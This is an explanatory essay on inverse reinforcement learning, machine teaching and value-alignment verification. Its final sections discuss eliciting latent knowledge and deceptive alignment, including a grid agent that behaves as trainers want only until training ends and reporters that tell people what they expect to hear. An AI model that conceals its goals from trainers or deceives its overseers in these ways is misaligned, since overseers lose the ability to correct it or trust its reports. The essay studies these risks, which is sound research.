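Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between their options. If such an agent chooses A over B 50.1% of the time but is recorded as doing so 49.9% of the time, the learner infers the opposite preference. They note that such agents are unlikely and that one could exclude them by assuming a minimum size for the rewards.

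*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets a more favorable result by assuming that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behavior in every environment. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behavior does, apart from the usual sampling error. This result applies to an expert who is slightly wrong about the objective, or whose choices are somewhat noisier than the learner thinks, but not to the student, whose behavior fits only a reward function far from the true one.

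Experiments suggest that the difficulties also arise outside the worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite Lawrence Chan and others (2021), who simulated many biases from behavioral psychology. A wrong model of the human could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Rachel Freedman and others (2020) examined learners that are wrong about which options the person had, and found that the results can be catastrophic. For example, if the door to the study was locked on half of the evenings, a learner that doesn't know this will assume the person chose the lounge on those evenings.

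### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

A demonstrator who seems weak-willed may instead have a false belief. The student might go to the lounge because of a false rumor that the teacher has canceled the exam. Economists treat this as a problem of inferring both preferences and beliefs from the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on this problem in economics and machine learning.

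Without further assumptions, an observer of two rooms with two actions would have to infer four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and a discount factor from only two numbers, the student's choice probabilities. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make the same assumption implicitly, even though they never estimate the probabilities.

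If the goal is known, an observer can infer the demonstrator's beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and others (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form of the server's beliefs. This let them infer what servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. The method works because we can safely assume that professionals want to win. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on the harder case, in which the observer knows neither the goal nor whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimize.

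*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) addresses part of that case. In *rational inattention* models, people decide how much effort to spend learning about their options, starting from prior beliefs that may be wrong. In a benchmark version without hidden differences between people, an observer who doesn't know those beliefs can recover one of the model's two utility functions, but only certain features of the other. If the observer knows both utility functions and the cost of attention, they can recover people's prior beliefs, including mistaken ones, from their choices.

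Another possible explanation for the student's evenings is *present bias*, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Suppose an evening of study has a payoff of −6 that night and 10 the next day, and the student halves all later payoffs. Tonight, studying is worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the student goes to the lounge. Tomorrow's study session is worth half of −6 + 10, or 2, so the student sincerely plans to study then. The next evening, the student makes the same calculation, goes to the lounge and postpones studying again.

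*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) looks for conditions under which choices reveal such a bias. It uses *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that certain circumstances leave a person's immediate utility unchanged. These assumptions have to come from outside the data. For instance, an earlier exam date might change the future benefit of studying without changing how unpleasant it is tonight. The student's response then shows how much weight they give the future. The paper proves that once the discounting is known, the observer can find unique utility functions that explain the choices.

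A learner may receive no warning when its assumptions about the person are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this kind of error *behavioral misspecification*. There is still a well-defined reward function for the method to find, but it may not be the person's own.

A sound decision can look like a mistake if the record leaves out the reason for it. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment because a patient looks pale, but the hospital's database may not mention this. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that such omissions can lead a learner to the wrong reward function. It proposes a method that searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough,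 missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistake.

The demonstrator's planner may also change during the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring people's biases assumed a fixed policy, and studies demonstrators who are still learning. A beginner may have the same goal throughout but be much better at achieving it in the last hundred attempts than in the first hundred. A learner that pooled these attempts would wrongly assume that they all came from a single policy.

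## Choosing the most informative demonstrations

Even a demonstrator who never makes mistakes can waste the learner's time. A hundred films with the cheese in the corner say less about the mouse's goal than one film with the cheese at the bottom of the left-hand column. *Machine teaching* is the problem of choosing the training set when the teacher already knows the target. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an optimization:

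minimize cost(D), subject to loss(ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ is what the learner infers from D

D is the set of demonstrations, and its cost is usually the number of demonstrations it contains. An IRL learner acts on the reward function it has inferred, and its loss is how much less reward it earns than an optimal policy would, measured by the teacher's reward function. The teacher doesn't try to make the learner recover the exact reward function, because many reward functions explain the same behavior.

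*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) points out that machine teaching assumes a teacher who knows the target cannot give the target to the learner directly, and that the learner can only learn from demonstrations. The paper applies machine teaching to people who teach robots. It proposes guiding them with near-optimal demonstrations of an example skill, and hypothesizes that they will then also teach other skills better.

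### Waiting, asking and teaching

The clerk's refund rule shows how much the number of examples needed depends on who picks them. Suppose again that refunds start at day 10 and parcels are 1 to 30 days late. If every delay is equally likely, a learner that takes letters as they come needs 45 on average to see both a parcel 9 days late and one 10 days late. A learner that can ask about any delay needs five questions to find the threshold, because there are 31 possible rules and each answer can rule out about half of those remaining. A teacher already knows the threshold and, as before, needs only two letters to show where it is. If parcels can be up to a million days late, the three numbers become 1.5 million, 20 and 2.

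### Why the starting cell matters

Brown and Niekum illustrate the same point for rewards with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top middle cell is gray and the others are white. A run ends in the top left cell. The agent's reward is w₀ in each white cell and w₁ in the gray one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the top right cell, the demonstrator takes the longer route around the gray cell, moving down, left, left and up.

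This choice tells the learner that the long way is worth at least as much as the short one:

w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

The inequality simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The run also shows that w₀ ≤ 0, since otherwise the agent would delay ending the run to collect more reward. So the reward for a white cell is never positive, and the penalty for the gray cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

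A run that starts in the bottom middle cell goes left and then up. Going up through the gray cell would have been just as short, so this run shows only that w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀. The weights w₀ = −1 and w₁ = −2 satisfy both constraints, but a learner that inferred them would cross the gray cell whenever it started at the top right. The run from the top right cell rules out those weights, and no other demonstration in this grid can narrow the possible weights further.

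### Covering the half-spaces

Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a line or, with more features, of a flat surface. This side is called a *half-space*, and the feasible rewards are the weights that lie in all of the half-spaces. Brown and Niekum's method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, looks for a small set of demonstrations that together supply every half-space needed to determine the feasible rewards.

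1. *Compute the half-spaces.* Find the best policy for the true reward. For each state and action, work out how much of each feature the agent will meet, with discounting, if it takes that action and then follows the policy. Comparing the best action in a state with each alternative gives one inequality.
2. *Drop the redundant ones.* An agent in the gray cell could bump into the wall and stay there one step longer. That it leaves at once shows that w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀, but this already follows from w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ and w₀ ≤ 0. Linear programming finds such cases quickly.
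3. *List what each demonstration supplies.* Generate a run from every starting state and note which of the remaining half-spaces it gives.
4. *Cover greedily.* Pick the run that supplies the most missing half-spaces, and repeat until none is missing.

In the six-cell grid, two half-spaces remain after the second step. The run from the top right cell gives both, and every other run gives only w₀ ≤ 0, so the method picks that run and stops. It solves the planning problem only once, whereas a brute-force search would have to apply an IRL algorithm to every candidate set.

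Cakmak and Lopes proposed an earlier method in 2012 that picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the set of feasible rewards. It estimates the volume by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfy the inequalities so far. With many features, the count can reach zero while much about the reward is still undetermined.

Ties cause another problem. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner can infer that their values are equal, because each must be worth at least as much as the other. The feasible rewards then lie on a flat surface, which has zero volume however wide it is, so the method stops even if there is more to teach.

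Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state and action.

| Method | State–action pairs | Wrong actions | Reward lost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume minimization, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Set cover, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 |
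| Random pairs from the best policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

Volume minimization did badly mainly because it stopped too early. The random pairs are a fairer comparison because there were about as many of them as the set-cover method chose. Choosing pairs by set cover instead of at random reduced wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.7%. The gain in reward was small, though, because most of the mistakes made with random pairs lowered reward only slightly.

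### What the guarantee covers

Brown and Niekum describe their set as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the best one. For greedy covering, this normally means that if the smallest sufficient set has n demonstrations, the first n greedy choices supply at least 63% of the half-spaces. Supplying the rest can take more demonstrations, and in general the total is only guaranteed to be within a logarithmic factor of n, as it was for Goldman and Kearns's greedy demonstrator.

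The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors and that the learner treats each one as a set of inequalities. Three standard IRL methods treat demonstrations this way when they assume the demonstrator is completely reliable. The learner must also avoid constant rewards, which fit any behavior.

A further exception seems necessary for the weights w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1. They aren't constant, and they satisfy both inequalities of the six-cell grid. But they put no penalty on white cells, so an agent that wanders among them forever does as well as one that finishes. A learner that picked these weights might never reach the end.

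Even when these conditions hold, the chosen set guarantees the intended behavior only in the environment where the teacher demonstrated, and only if the reward depends on the features the learner uses. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity whenever another environment allows comparisons that the first one doesn't. For example, feedback in a maze without lava can't show how bad lava is.

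Their method therefore applies set cover twice, first to choose environments and then to choose feedback within them. They tested it on families of 50 small grids with a shared reward function, holding out ten grids. Learners taught this way lost no reward on those ten, while learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback lost some. The random feedback came from slightly more grids (for demonstrations, an average of 5.2 against 4.3), so a wider spread of environments doesn't explain the difference. The held-out grids came from the same source as the others, so the result doesn't cover other kinds of grid.

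Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with judgments about which of two runs is better. One demonstration implies many inequalities, because the run shown must be at least as good as every alternative from the same start, while a comparison implies only one. Demonstrations left the smallest set of feasible rewards after five items of feedback, but comparisons left a smaller set than demonstrations when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank two bad runs, which a perfect demonstrator never shows.

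### When the learner sees or moves differently

If the learner lacks some of the teacher's features, the best behavior may not be the best demonstration. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) uses a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent must move left or right at every step. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to be there as often as the teacher is.

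The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. This learner can't distinguish that from going to the left-hand end and alternating there, which earns −0.75. Alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right earns the teacher only 0.25 per step, but it is a safer demonstration because its mirror image earns the learner −0.25 instead of −0.75.

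Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the *teaching risk*, which is the length of the part of the reward's weight vector that lies in directions the learner cannot see, divided by the vector's full length. It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 1. Better demonstrations can't reduce it, but giving the learner new features can. If the learner could also recognize the right-hand cell, the risk would fall to about 0.77, and if it could recognize both end cells, the risk would fall to about 0.45. Haug and colleagues propose adding whichever feature reduces the risk most.

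Learners with different bodies may also need different demonstrations, even when they want the same thing. Suppose a steep path leads to a reward of 2 per step and an easy path leads to a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learner that always manages the steep path should take it, while one that slips back 95% of the time should take the easy path, so no single demonstration at the fork is right for both. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) proves that for any set of demonstrations that leaves out at least one state, there are two learners that differ only in what their actions do but end up with different policies.

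A teacher that is unsure about the learner can watch it and adapt. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher that checks the learner's current policy before each demonstration, like a driving instructor who sees that a student can't park and then demonstrates parking. In the paper's driving simulator, a teacher with only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy did nearly as well as one that knew exactly how the learner updates.

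That estimate came from many runs by the learner. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) allows only one run per round. The teacher picks a starting state, infers from the learner's run what reward the learner is pursuing, and then chooses the next demonstration.

### How good are the learner's own questions?

A learner that asks for demonstrations can't use the set-cover method, because the method needs the answer in advance. But the method shows roughly how fast any learner could learn, so it provides a benchmark for rules that choose which demonstrations to request. Brown and Niekum compared three such rules on 100 random 10 by 10 grids. In each round, the learner named a state and received an optimal 20-step demonstration starting there.

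- *Maximum entropy* asks about the state where the learner is least sure which action the demonstrator would take.
- *Maximum information gain* asks for the run that it expects to change its beliefs most.
- *Maximum value at risk* asks about the state where its current choice might be most costly. It measures this by the loss that it thinks it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

All three rules performed similarly at first. Later, the entropy rule did no better than random questions, possibly because a state with several equally good actions still looks uncertain after the learner has asked about it. The other two rules did better, and the value-at-risk rule came close to the benchmark. That rule directs questions toward mistakes that would matter, while the entropy rule treats all uncertainty alike. The benchmark is a greedy approximation, so a perfect choice of runs might do even better.

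### People who show instead of do

People seem to choose informative demonstrations without being told to. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models someone who is only doing a task as picking runs that earn a high reward, and someone who is showing it as picking runs from which an observer would infer the right reward.

Suppose a person starts at the bottom left of a room and wants to reach the top right corner, and an observer thinks the bottom right corner is an equally likely goal. Going up first and going right first are equally short, so a person who is only doing the task picks each half the time. Someone heading for the bottom right corner would go up first only, say, 10% of the time. An observer who sees a first step up therefore gives the true goal a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. After a first step to the right, that probability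 is 36%. If the person chooses in proportion to these probabilities, as one version of the model assumes, they go up first 70% of the time.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the rest earned one if a partner who watched them could then find it. For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the more revealing route. People who were showing a partner the goal took that route on an average of 1.8 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

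The second experiment used floor tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were showing the task took detours to walk on several safe colors. They also returned to squares they had already visited 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people who were only doing the task. These detours showed an observer that the tiles were safe, though they didn't help reach the goal. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were showing, even though it assumed that everyone was only doing the task.

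A learner that knows it has a teacher can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose the teacher in the six-cell grid shows a run from the bottom middle cell. The learner could infer that the teacher doesn't put avoiding gray above almost everything else, because a teacher who did would have started at the top right.

Brown and Niekum build this reasoning into a method called BIO-IRL (Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL). For each candidate reward function, the learner computes the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. It also finds the demonstrations the set-cover method would have chosen to teach that reward, and measures how much more or less informative the actual ones are. It then multiplies the likelihood by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the size of that difference. λ represents the learner's confidence that it has a teacher, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary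 Bayesian IRL.

BIO-IRL learned faster than the ordinary method in a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins. But the demonstrations came from the set-cover method, so the teacher behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

### Cooperation and misplaced trust

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as one game. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper proves that a person who acts as if alone can do worse than one who takes the robot's learning into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has a reason to act informatively because doing so makes the robot more helpful.

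*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up could mislead the robot about which recipe the person wants. Waiting would waste a lone cook's time, but here it is a signal, and a robot that expected the person to act as if cooking alone would misread it.

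*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that a robot does worse when it wrongly assumes a person is teaching than when it makes the opposite mistake. Suppose pavement is always allowed, and grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. When grass is allowed, a teacher always walks on it, while a person who isn't teaching does so half the time. If the robot sees someone on the pavement and assumes they aren't teaching, it gives "forbidden" a probability of two thirds. If it assumes they are teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

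Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Call a robot *literal* if it assumes that the person isn't teaching. The proof puts the four pairings in order, from best to worst:

1. A teacher with a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a teacher with a literal robot, because the first robot responds to teachers in the best possible way.
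2. A teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a non-teacher with a literal robot, because teaching means improving on ordinary behavior for that robot's benefit.
3. A non-teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a non-teacher with a robot that expects teaching, because the literal robot responds to non-teachers in the best possible way.

So a literal robot that meets a teacher never does worse than a robot that wrongly expects one.

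Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the data from the colored tiles. Even with people who had been asked to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of these people fit the teacher model better than the non-teacher model. But in simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching still beat the literal robot, even though its accuracy fell to 90%. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

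A more accurate model of people won't necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behavior better overall and still lead to worse inferences if it misjudges the few ambiguous actions that the inference depends on. It seems safer for a robot that learns from people to benefit from their teaching without relying on it.

### Testing an agent instead of teaching it

A teacher's examples can also be used to test an agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short test that shows whether an agent's behavior is optimal under the tester's reward function. The test should work for any agent, and the tester only needs to learn whether the agent passes, not what its exact reward function is.

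If the tester can only watch actions, no finite test gives certainty. An agent that takes the right action in some state 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there. More checks lower that chance but never bring it to zero.

The situation improves if the agent is *rational*, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under some reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features the agent shares with the tester. The tester can then check the inequalities from the set-cover method, but must make them strict. In the six-cell grid, the agent passes if w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. This excludes the agent that gets zero reward for white cells and might wander forever. Any agent that passes is aligned in that environment, though the proof doesn't show that every aligned agent passes.

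The tester can calculate the weights without reading them directly, by asking for the agent's reward in at most k well-chosen states, where k is the number of features. The tester can also ask which of two runs the agent prefers. In one grid, where an agent has to cross an island to a goal without falling into the water, two such questions are enough. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checks that it would rather walk than enter the water.

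Brown and colleagues also tried tests in a driving simulator, where the tester had no explicit reward function and the tests came from the tester's preferences between runs. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment can check an agent for every environment with the same states and reward function, up to a chosen loss, with just two. Amin and Singh needed more environments for more precision because they were using gambles to search for an unknown reward. A tester already knows what reward to expect, so two rounds of gambles are enough. If a state's reward should be 0.85, the agent should give up that state for an 86% chance of the best state but not for an 84% chance.

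The required precision depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, keeping the total loss below 1 requires the two reward functions to agree to within 0.05 in every state. The tester must also see the agent's whole policy in both environments, and the agent must act on the same reward function after the test as during it. The certificate covers new walls, new actions and new discount factors, but not states missing from the test.

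## Rival functions that no available demonstration excludes

Teaching sets and tests work only if someone can produce each distinguishing input and knows its correct answer. Sometimes nobody can produce the input until the system is in use, or people can produce it but would give the wrong answer. In other cases, the input has a feature that marks it as real use and that no demonstration can have.

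### Inputs that nobody can produce yet

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) mentions its factors as an example of something that is too hard to compute during training but that a system might encounter later.

Suppose a company trains a program to answer letters. One rival of the intended function answers every letter correctly unless the letter contains the two prime factors of a large number that the company can't factor, in which case it grants whatever refund the writer wants. The rival function can recognize such a letter by multiplying the two primes and comparing the result with the large number. The company knows how such a letter should be answered, but it can't write one to use as a demonstration because it doesn't know the primes.

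The company could choose two primes whose product has 617 digits and demonstrate an ordinary answer to a letter that contains them. That would exclude a rule that makes an exception for the factors of any 617-digit number, but not a rule that makes an exception only for the factors of RSA-2048.

A preference for simpler functions helps here, because the rival's description would normally contain the intended function plus the exception. But suppose the company wants the program to raise an alarm if a letter contains the two primes, since that would mean encryption based on numbers of this size is no longer safe. The intended function then has the longer description, and the learner will choose the version without the alarm. Teaching the alarm by example would require a letter with the two primes, which the company doesn't have, so it would have to write the alarm into the program by hand.

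### Inputs that people would label wrongly

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera recording and a plan, which is a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, so the predicted video looks perfect.

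To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the easy cases, where the plan and the video leave no doubt about what happened.

Two different reporters fit all of these labels. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ only when that person would be wrong.

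A recording of a successful deception therefore distinguishes the translator from the simulator, but a person would label it "yes", and that label excludes the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 recordings and get 20 wrong. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,980. A learner that tolerates errors might still select the translator if it were simpler. But if the learner minimizes the length of a function plus its list of exceptions, it selects the translator only if the translator is more than about 205 bits shorter than the simulator, because specifying which 20 of the 10,000 answers to reverse takes about 205 bits.

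Leaving out every doubtful recording would remove the errors, but the two reporters would then fit the data equally well.

### Attempts to favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in every case they can think of, so they reject a proposed method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

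They begin with better labels, which a trusted person could produce by operating the vault, trying to fool an observer, and then labeling the recording. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would then contradict the operator's correct label. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would match it and still miss tampering based on physics that no person understands.

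AI assistants could teach people more physics, but learning everything the predictor has learned may take people an unreasonable amount of effort. If they adopted the predictor's model of the world instead, they might not recognize anything in it as a diamond.

Other remedies keep the same labels and try to change which reporter training selects. One is to penalize complexity, which is meant to favor the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything in the recording, while the translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator can find the diamond by searching those positions.

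However, the simulator's length depends only on the person it simulates, while the translator's length can grow with the predictor. A predictor that works with atoms or physical fields needs a longer translation than one that works with solid objects. If the translation is long enough, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the evidence. But if that reasoning is easy for the training examples, the time it takes stays fixed as the predictor grows, and looking things up in a huge predictor may take longer than that. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a set of harder examples could give the translator a lasting advantage.

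"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's calculations. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out whether the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. This penalty can fail if the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain can therefore stop reading the calculations earlier than the translator can.

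Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The simulator works with any predictor that produces the same videos, while the translator depends on one predictor's internal details. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This adds little length if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model that applies the same physical laws to every atom might be.

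Finally, people could compare answers across recordings. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there looks suspicious. But a better simulator would give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. How hard this is depends mostly on the checks and on human reasoning, so it could still be easier than translating a very complicated predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive.

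Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's later prize contest used extra tasks to detect whether a reporter contained a model of human judgment. The center's *ELK prize results* argues that a simulator could contain such a model in a scrambled form that does badly on those tasks.

In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A few years later, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* noted that there was still no surefire way to recover what a model knows. The worst-case problem appears to remain open as of late 2026.

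### Inputs marked as real use

A rule like Goodman's "grue" could give the intended answers to letters dated before a program's launch and different answers to letters dated after it. The company can exclude this rule by putting later dates on some of the training letters. But demonstrations can't exclude a rule that gives different answers only to letters whose answers nobody will correct, because a demonstrator who supplies the right answer to a letter has corrected it.

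Hubinger and colleagues show how a learned goal could produce such a rule. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 by 3 grid. It wants to reach the top right corner, B, in as many of five runs as possible, but its trainers want it to go to the top left corner, A. The agent knows this, and it knows that the trainers will change its goal to A if it goes to B in either of the first two runs, but will make no changes after the second.

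If the agent goes to B during training, it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Its best strategy is therefore to behave during training exactly as an agent whose goal is A would. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires a goal that extends beyond the current run, some knowledge of what the trainers are selecting for, and an expectation that the selection will end.

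Hiding the mark would help a good deal in this example. If the agent couldn't tell which run it was in and went to B with probability p each time, its average number of visits would be

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)²

This is highest at p = 5/9 (about 0.56), although the paper gives 0.61. An agent following this strategy would reveal itself in at least one of the two training runs about 80% of the time.

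Hiding every difference between training and deployment is much harder. Hubinger and colleagues list differences such as a simulated environment in training and, in deployment, a longer running time, more accumulated memories, and a good opportunity to act against the programmers. A system that solves new problems must encounter situations it did not encounter in training.

### Why training may not single out a goal

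The agent in the grid already has the wrong goal, but Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce such a goal. Suppose that, in the training environment, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which always works after ten seconds. The trainers reward the agent when the lamp comes on. An agent with the goal of pressing buttons and an agent with the goal of producing light will both press the button as often as possible.

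The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so an observer could work out that the light earns it. But training selects agents by what they do, and an agent that pursues the light acts the same as one that pursues the press. The timing therefore gives neither agent an advantage.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that when training data fit many goals, most agents that do well will have a wrong one. More varied environments can exclude wrong goals like the button, but they can't exclude the goals of an agent that acts as intended only until training ends. Such an agent could have almost any long-term goal, much as any reward function fits any behavior if the planner can vary too.

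### Does pretraining supply the right goal?

Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the order of training makes this outcome unlikely. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. By the end of it, they have a concept of following instructions within ethical limits. Wheaton sees little reason for them to have long-term goals by then, because pretraining gives a model no incentive to sacrifice accuracy on one word for accuracy on later ones.

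When developers then train the model to follow instructions, it only has to adopt a concept it already has. If the model starts to pursue another goal, that goal will sometimes lead to worse answers, and each correction will push the model toward the intended goal. To avoid these corrections, the model would need long-term goals and knowledge of its own training before it had adopted the intended goal.

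Critics answer that pretraining may supply the dangerous parts too, because human writing contains plenty of deception and long-term planning, and some of it explains how developers train models. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a learner can represent the intended goal without adopting it. For example, an agent that only pretends to share the goal must represent it accurately.

The concept of following instructions also has a close rival, writing whatever the person judging the answer will approve of. A pretrained model plausibly has both concepts. They give different answers where the judges make mistakes, and there the labels match the rival, just as they match the human simulator. The rival would therefore fit the training set better than the intended goal, although Wheaton finds it hard to imagine a wrong goal that fits a varied training set perfectly. Wheaton's estimate of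 less than 1% leaves out models that aim directly at reward, so it provides little evidence about this possibility.

### What can we learn from counting goals?

In a report on deceptive AI, Carlsmith describes a *counting argument* that training should, other things equal, produce a model that behaves well only to get through training. Such a model could have any of a great many goals, whereas a model that behaves well because it has the intended goal needs a fairly specific one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a deceptive model are reason only to give the possibility substantial weight.

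In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. After 992 training problems, 19,999^99,999,008 functions still fit them all. On average, these functions give the right sum for one new problem in 19,999. If training picked one of these functions uniformly at random, a network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but real networks generalize.

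Networks can represent the bad functions. A group led by Tom Goldstein deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail elsewhere. On a yes-or-no task, these networks scored below 53% on new examples, close to chance. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though the bad networks' parameters were often close to those of the good one.

The result of a count also depends on what we count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle.

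Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count programs or network settings, not functions. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of space. A function that needs 100 of them leaves 900 free, so 2^900 versions of the program compute it. A function that needs 110 bits has only 2^890 versions, or 1/1,024 as many. Counting this way favors simpler functions, and it predicts that networks will generalize.

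In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that this version still favors wrong goals. Many goals have short descriptions, and a sufficiently capable agent with almost any of them would give the right answers in training so that it could pursue its goal later. He adds that deception takes more computation than honesty, which makes deception less likely if training favors fast programs.

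Belrose and Pope object that training real networks doesn't select programs by length. They argue that these networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that training is over. They put the chance that future systems will become deceptive without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less.

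That figure seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about these preferences. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger concedes that they are poorly understood and analyzes two accounts of them separately. Carlsmith finds much of the discussion vague about what "simple" means and how training selects for simplicity.

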